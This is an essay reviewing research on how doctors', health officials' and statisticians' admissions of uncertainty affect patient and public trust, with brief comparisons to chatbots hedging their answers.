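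Another review, *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, points out that the survey recorded how people thought a patient's confidence would change, not how it did change. Older patients with more experience of their doctor were more tolerant of uncertainty. That makes sense if patients give one "I don't know" little weight against years of other evidence about their doctor.

In *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, Bhise, Meyer, Menon and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment in which 71 American parents read about a child with a three-week history of stomach pain. The doctor was "not sure" of the diagnosis in one version, listed several possible diagnoses in another, and named the most likely ones in a third. Parents who read the "not sure" version trusted the doctor less, thought the doctor less competent and were less inclined to follow the advice.

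Some of the extra trust in the other two doctors may be deserved, because a list of possible causes is more informative to a parent than "not sure". But all three doctors were uncertain, and no parent read about a doctor who gave a confident diagnosis. The experiment therefore shows which way of expressing uncertainty parents trust most, but can't show whether a doctor loses trust by expressing it. With about 24 parents per version, it could reliably detect only large differences, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more.

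The result resembles what Kim and colleagues found with AI, where "I'm not sure" led people to blame the system's limitations more often than "It's not clear" did. A developer who responded to these findings by making a chatbot list possible diagnoses instead of admitting ignorance might preserve trust that the chatbot hasn't earned. A language model can produce a plausible list for almost any symptom, whether or not it can identify the right diagnosis.

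Patients' reactions can also depend on factors unrelated to the diagnosis. Dahm and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Cousin and colleagues in which male patients were less satisfied when a female doctor expressed uncertainty, but not when a male doctor did. A doctor's sex doesn't indicate whether the doctor's doubts are justified, so such a difference can't be warranted.

Admitting doubt may still improve patients' decisions. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, people watched videos of a doctor who expressed more or less uncertainty. One participant said that words like "likely" and "unlikely" made the doctor seem more honest, while a few thought the doctor lacked confidence. Some participants suggested that patients who had heard the doubts would be more likely to follow advice about when to come back. This is only their guess, but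 if they are right, admitting doubt could protect a patient whose illness gets worse, even if the patient thinks slightly less of the doctor.

### Satisfaction after real consultations

Written cases and videos leave out most of what happens between a doctor and a patient. For *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters*, Gordon, Joos and Byrne (2000) recorded 43 doctors with 216 of their regular patients at an American clinic. The doctors expressed uncertainty in 71% of visits. Patients were more satisfied when doctors expressed more uncertainty, which seems to contradict the survey by Ogden and colleagues.

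However, the doctors who expressed more uncertainty also said more positive things, gave more information and treated patients more as partners. Once the researchers took this behaviour into account, uncertainty was no longer separately linked to satisfaction. Patients who were better educated, wanted more information or asked more questions also heard their doctors express more uncertainty. The study therefore shows that doctors can often admit uncertainty and still have satisfied patients, but not that admitting it pleases patients.

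A larger 2007 study by Epstein and colleagues had a similar result. They recorded 100 doctors with actors posing as patients and separately surveyed 4,746 real patients. According to Dahm and colleagues, doctors who openly admitted uncertainty did not get lower ratings for trust, knowledge or support. The real patients who gave these ratings had not heard the recorded admissions, so the ratings reflect a doctor's general standing rather than the immediate effect of an "I don't know".

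Admissions of uncertainty may be less welcome when the stakes are higher. *Communicating uncertainty can lead to less decision satisfaction* (Politi, Clark and colleagues, 2011) studied 75 women at a breast health centre in Rhode Island. Each had to choose between treatments, such as removing a lump or the whole breast, when the evidence showed no clear best option. A researcher sat in on the appointment and scored how fully the surgeon explained the uncertainty. One to two weeks later, before any surgery, the women rated their satisfaction with how they had made the decision.

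Among the 46 women with cancer, those whose surgeons explained more of the uncertainty were less satisfied. The link was weaker when surgeons involved the women more in the decision. Politi and colleagues found no such link among the other 29, who faced decisions about prevention. The amount of uncertainty surgeons explained was also unrelated to which treatment the women chose, how aggressive it was, or whether it matched the medical team's recommendation.

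Lower satisfaction doesn't mean that these women decided badly. A patient who knows that the evidence can't settle the choice between two operations has good reason to feel uneasy, and she might have felt content if her surgeon had hidden this. Politi and colleagues suggest judging decisions by whether patients know their options, have a realistic view of the risks and choose what fits their preferences. They measured none of these, so they couldn't tell whether the less satisfied women had decided better or worse. The study also involved only five surgeons, whose patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record.

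### Honest but less competent

Health officials usually speak to people who have never met them, so an admission of uncertainty may be one of the few things those people can judge them by. Johnson and Slovic (1995), in *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, tested the common view that admitting uncertainty increases respect for a government agency. Their earlier report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (1994), describes the studies in more detail.

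In one study, 180 people each read a made-up news story about a chemical from an abandoned waste site. Some stories gave a single EPA estimate of the extra risk of cancer, such as one in 1,000. Others added that the true risk could be as low as zero or ten times as high. One member of a focus group called the EPA "the honest imbeciles". Of the 56 people who read about a range and recognised that it was a range, 66% agreed that discussing it made the agency seem more honest, and 34% agreed that it made the agency seem less competent.

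These percentages probably overstate the effect, because the questions prompted people to consider particular things. In a later study in the report, 217 participants read about either a range or a single number. The two groups did not differ significantly in how honest or competent they thought the agency was. Their answers depended far more on their general outlook, such as whether they trusted the government to manage risks.

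Many readers also missed the uncertainty or saw it where there was none. In the same study, 17% of those who read a range said the story gave a single number, and 54% of those who read a single number said it gave a range. If people make these mistakes when reading a short news story for a study, many chatbot users may not notice a hedge in a long answer.

The range also changed what people believed about the chemical. In the study of 180 people, 34% of those who recognised a range rated the risk as high, compared with 14% of those who recognised a single estimate. The higher ratings could be reasonable, even if the officials meant only to say how sure they were. If every value between zero and one in 100 were equally likely, the average risk would be one in 200, five times the best estimate of one in 1,000.

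People who agreed that a range of uncertainty is typical of good science were somewhat less likely to take the agency's range as a sign of incompetence (a correlation of −0.25). Similarly, the adults in the experiment by Kominsky and colleagues gave experts credit for admitting ignorance only when nobody could answer the question.

Later studies found the same split. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Averaging the responses would hide this disagreement, as it did in the finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues.

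### Ranges cost less trust than vague words

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) measured trust in a figure separately from trust in the people who produced it. Few of their topics concerned health, but the design suits questions about officials in general. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. The unemployment text said that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were out of work. One group saw only the estimate, another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

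| | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and words of doubt | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Expressing the uncertainty as a range had no significant effect on trust in the number or the writers. Expressing it in words reduced trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. Across four experiments with 4,249 people, ranges reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in the source by only 0.03. Words reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21.

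Part of this difference could be reasonable. The range shows that the unemployment figure is probably within about 5% of the truth, while "somewhat higher or lower" could mean 5% or 30%. A reader who trusts the vaguer statement less may be allowing for the larger possible error.

But people didn't respond much to how large the stated uncertainty was. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range for some readers, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot" for others. Neither change significantly affected how uncertain the number seemed. Readers trusted the number a little more with the smallest uncertainty than with the middle level, but no less with the largest. Most readers probably didn't know how wide a range is normal for unemployment figures.

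In the third experiment, an article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a margin of 99,000 either way. Trust in the number fell significantly when the article gave the margin as "±99,000", but not when it gave the same limits as a "range between 17,000 and 215,000". Both groups of readers had the same information, so at least one was not judging the number by its reliability alone. The margin was 85% of the reported fall, which ought to reduce trust a good deal, so the group that saw the range, whose trust barely fell, may have misjudged the number.

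Similarly, if a chatbot's developers replaced "I'm not sure" with a wide numerical range and trust went up, they might see this as a success even though users had only stopped noticing how little the chatbot knew.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics. Among 10,519 people, giving a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. The evidence is now fairly strong that officials can give a range without losing much trust. None of these experiments asked people to use the numbers to make a decision, so they don't show whether the ranges were useful.

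### When a confident claim turns out wrong

Most of these studies measure trust immediately after the admission, before anyone learns whether the expert was right. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, examined what happens after people learn the expert was wrong. In November 2020, before most people knew how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about one. Half read that the vaccine was 60% effective. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer to 40%.

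At first, the two groups trusted the government representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further in the group that had heard the confident announcement. That group's average trust ended 0.34 standard deviations below the other's, at about the 37th percentile of the group that had heard the range.

It is reasonable to treat the two speakers this way. Both were wrong, but the confident one missed by 20 points, while 40% was only 10 points below the other's range. Tenney and colleagues found the same pattern with witnesses, who lost more credibility when they had been confident about something they got wrong. The confident speaker also promised that the vaccine would let the government lift restrictions, while the other said only that it might. The experiment can't separate the effect of the range from the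 effects of the explanation and the more modest promises.

Although everyone had read the same final figure, those who had heard the confident announcement also thought the vaccine less effective than the other group did. If they had combined the two pieces of information sensibly, a firm 60% should have raised their estimate. They may have been disappointed, or their distrust of the speaker may have extended to the vaccine. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further, though the final gap between the groups was not statistically significant (p = .07).

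People who lose trust in a forecaster don't always change their behavior. Batteux and colleagues mention their own earlier research on investment, in which people lost trust in a forecaster who had failed to acknowledge uncertainty but did not withdraw their money. They also cite a study of intelligence forecasts, in which people who learned that a terrorist attack had happened put less blame on forecasters who had expressed uncertainty. A study of geological forecasts that they cite found no such benefit.

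A rough calculation shows when hedging protects trust on average. Let k be the trust a speaker loses by hedging a claim that nobody later contradicts, and let p be the chance that someone does contradict it. If hedging then leaves the speaker 0.34 standard deviations better off, it pays when:

p × 0.34 > (1 − p) × k, or p > k / (k + 0.34)

Van der Bles and colleagues found that trust fell by 0.03 when uncertainty was given as a range and by 0.21 when it was put in words. At those rates, hedging preserves more trust than it loses if the chance of being contradicted is above about 8% for a range or 38% for words. These thresholds combine experiments on different subjects, and a smaller contradiction would probably do less damage. They are also based only on trust in the speaker. An official who wants people to make good decisions has a reason to state the uncertainty even if nobody would ever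 find out about it.

No group in the experiment was told that later research had confirmed the announcement. In such a group, the confident speaker might have gained more trust than the cautious one, which would raise the limits. The experiment also used a single imaginary scenario, so people had no time to forget what the official had said.

### The expert's other claims

Few of these studies test whether people became better at judging which of the expert's other claims to trust. For example, a man whose doctor admits not knowing about a herbal remedy has to decide how far to trust the same doctor about ibuprofen.

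The closest test comes from van der Bles and colleagues, who asked readers in two of their experiments, with about 2,250 people in total, how far they trusted government statistics in general and the journalists who write articles like the one they had read. Expressing uncertainty about one figure had no significant effect on either. People therefore seem to have doubted only that figure, without trusting officials more or less for admitting the uncertainty. But one sentence in one article would be unlikely to change such general opinions.

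In their field experiment, the BBC News website showed readers different versions of a real article about the British labour market. One version gave the unemployment rate as 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" and all the other figures without any sign of uncertainty, just as a chatbot might hedge one answer and state the rest plainly. The 1,531 readers who answered the survey rated their trust in the unemployment rate, the statisticians and the journalist, and the range did not significantly affect any of the three. The survey did not ask about the other figures, so the experiment missed a good opportunity to test whether hedging one figure changes trust in the rest.

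Some evidence suggests that leaving out uncertainty can make people doubt other claims. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical about vaccines in general. About 61% of these people felt that key information had been missing, including on uncertainty and harms. Since long-established vaccines had not become less effective, some of this scepticism was probably misplaced. But the respondents were explaining their own views after the event, and some may have doubted all vaccines before the pandemic.

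### A doctor's admission and an AI's

Some patients now hear from both a doctor and an AI. In a 2026 experiment led by Penn State researchers, a chatbot played a human doctor who asked an AI system for a second opinion during a mental health consultation. When the AI agreed, people found the doctor's assessment more credible. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Neither adviser said "I don't know", so the experiment doesn't show whether people would respond better to that admission from a doctor or from an AI.

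A direct test would have a doctor and an AI admit uncertainty in identical words, and tell people that the two were equally accurate. Otherwise, people might react differently to the two admissions because they expected doctors to know more. Researchers would also have to decide what follows the admission, because a doctor who doesn't know can examine the patient, order a test or arrange another appointment, and patients may be reacting to this help as much as to the admission.

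An admission of ignorance can also be better evidence from a doctor than from a chatbot, or the reverse. A doctor risks their reputation by admitting ignorance, but researchers can check a chatbot's admissions more easily, by making it answer the medical questions it would normally decline and counting how many answers are wrong. Patients have no comparable record for their own doctor and must rely on what they have seen themselves.
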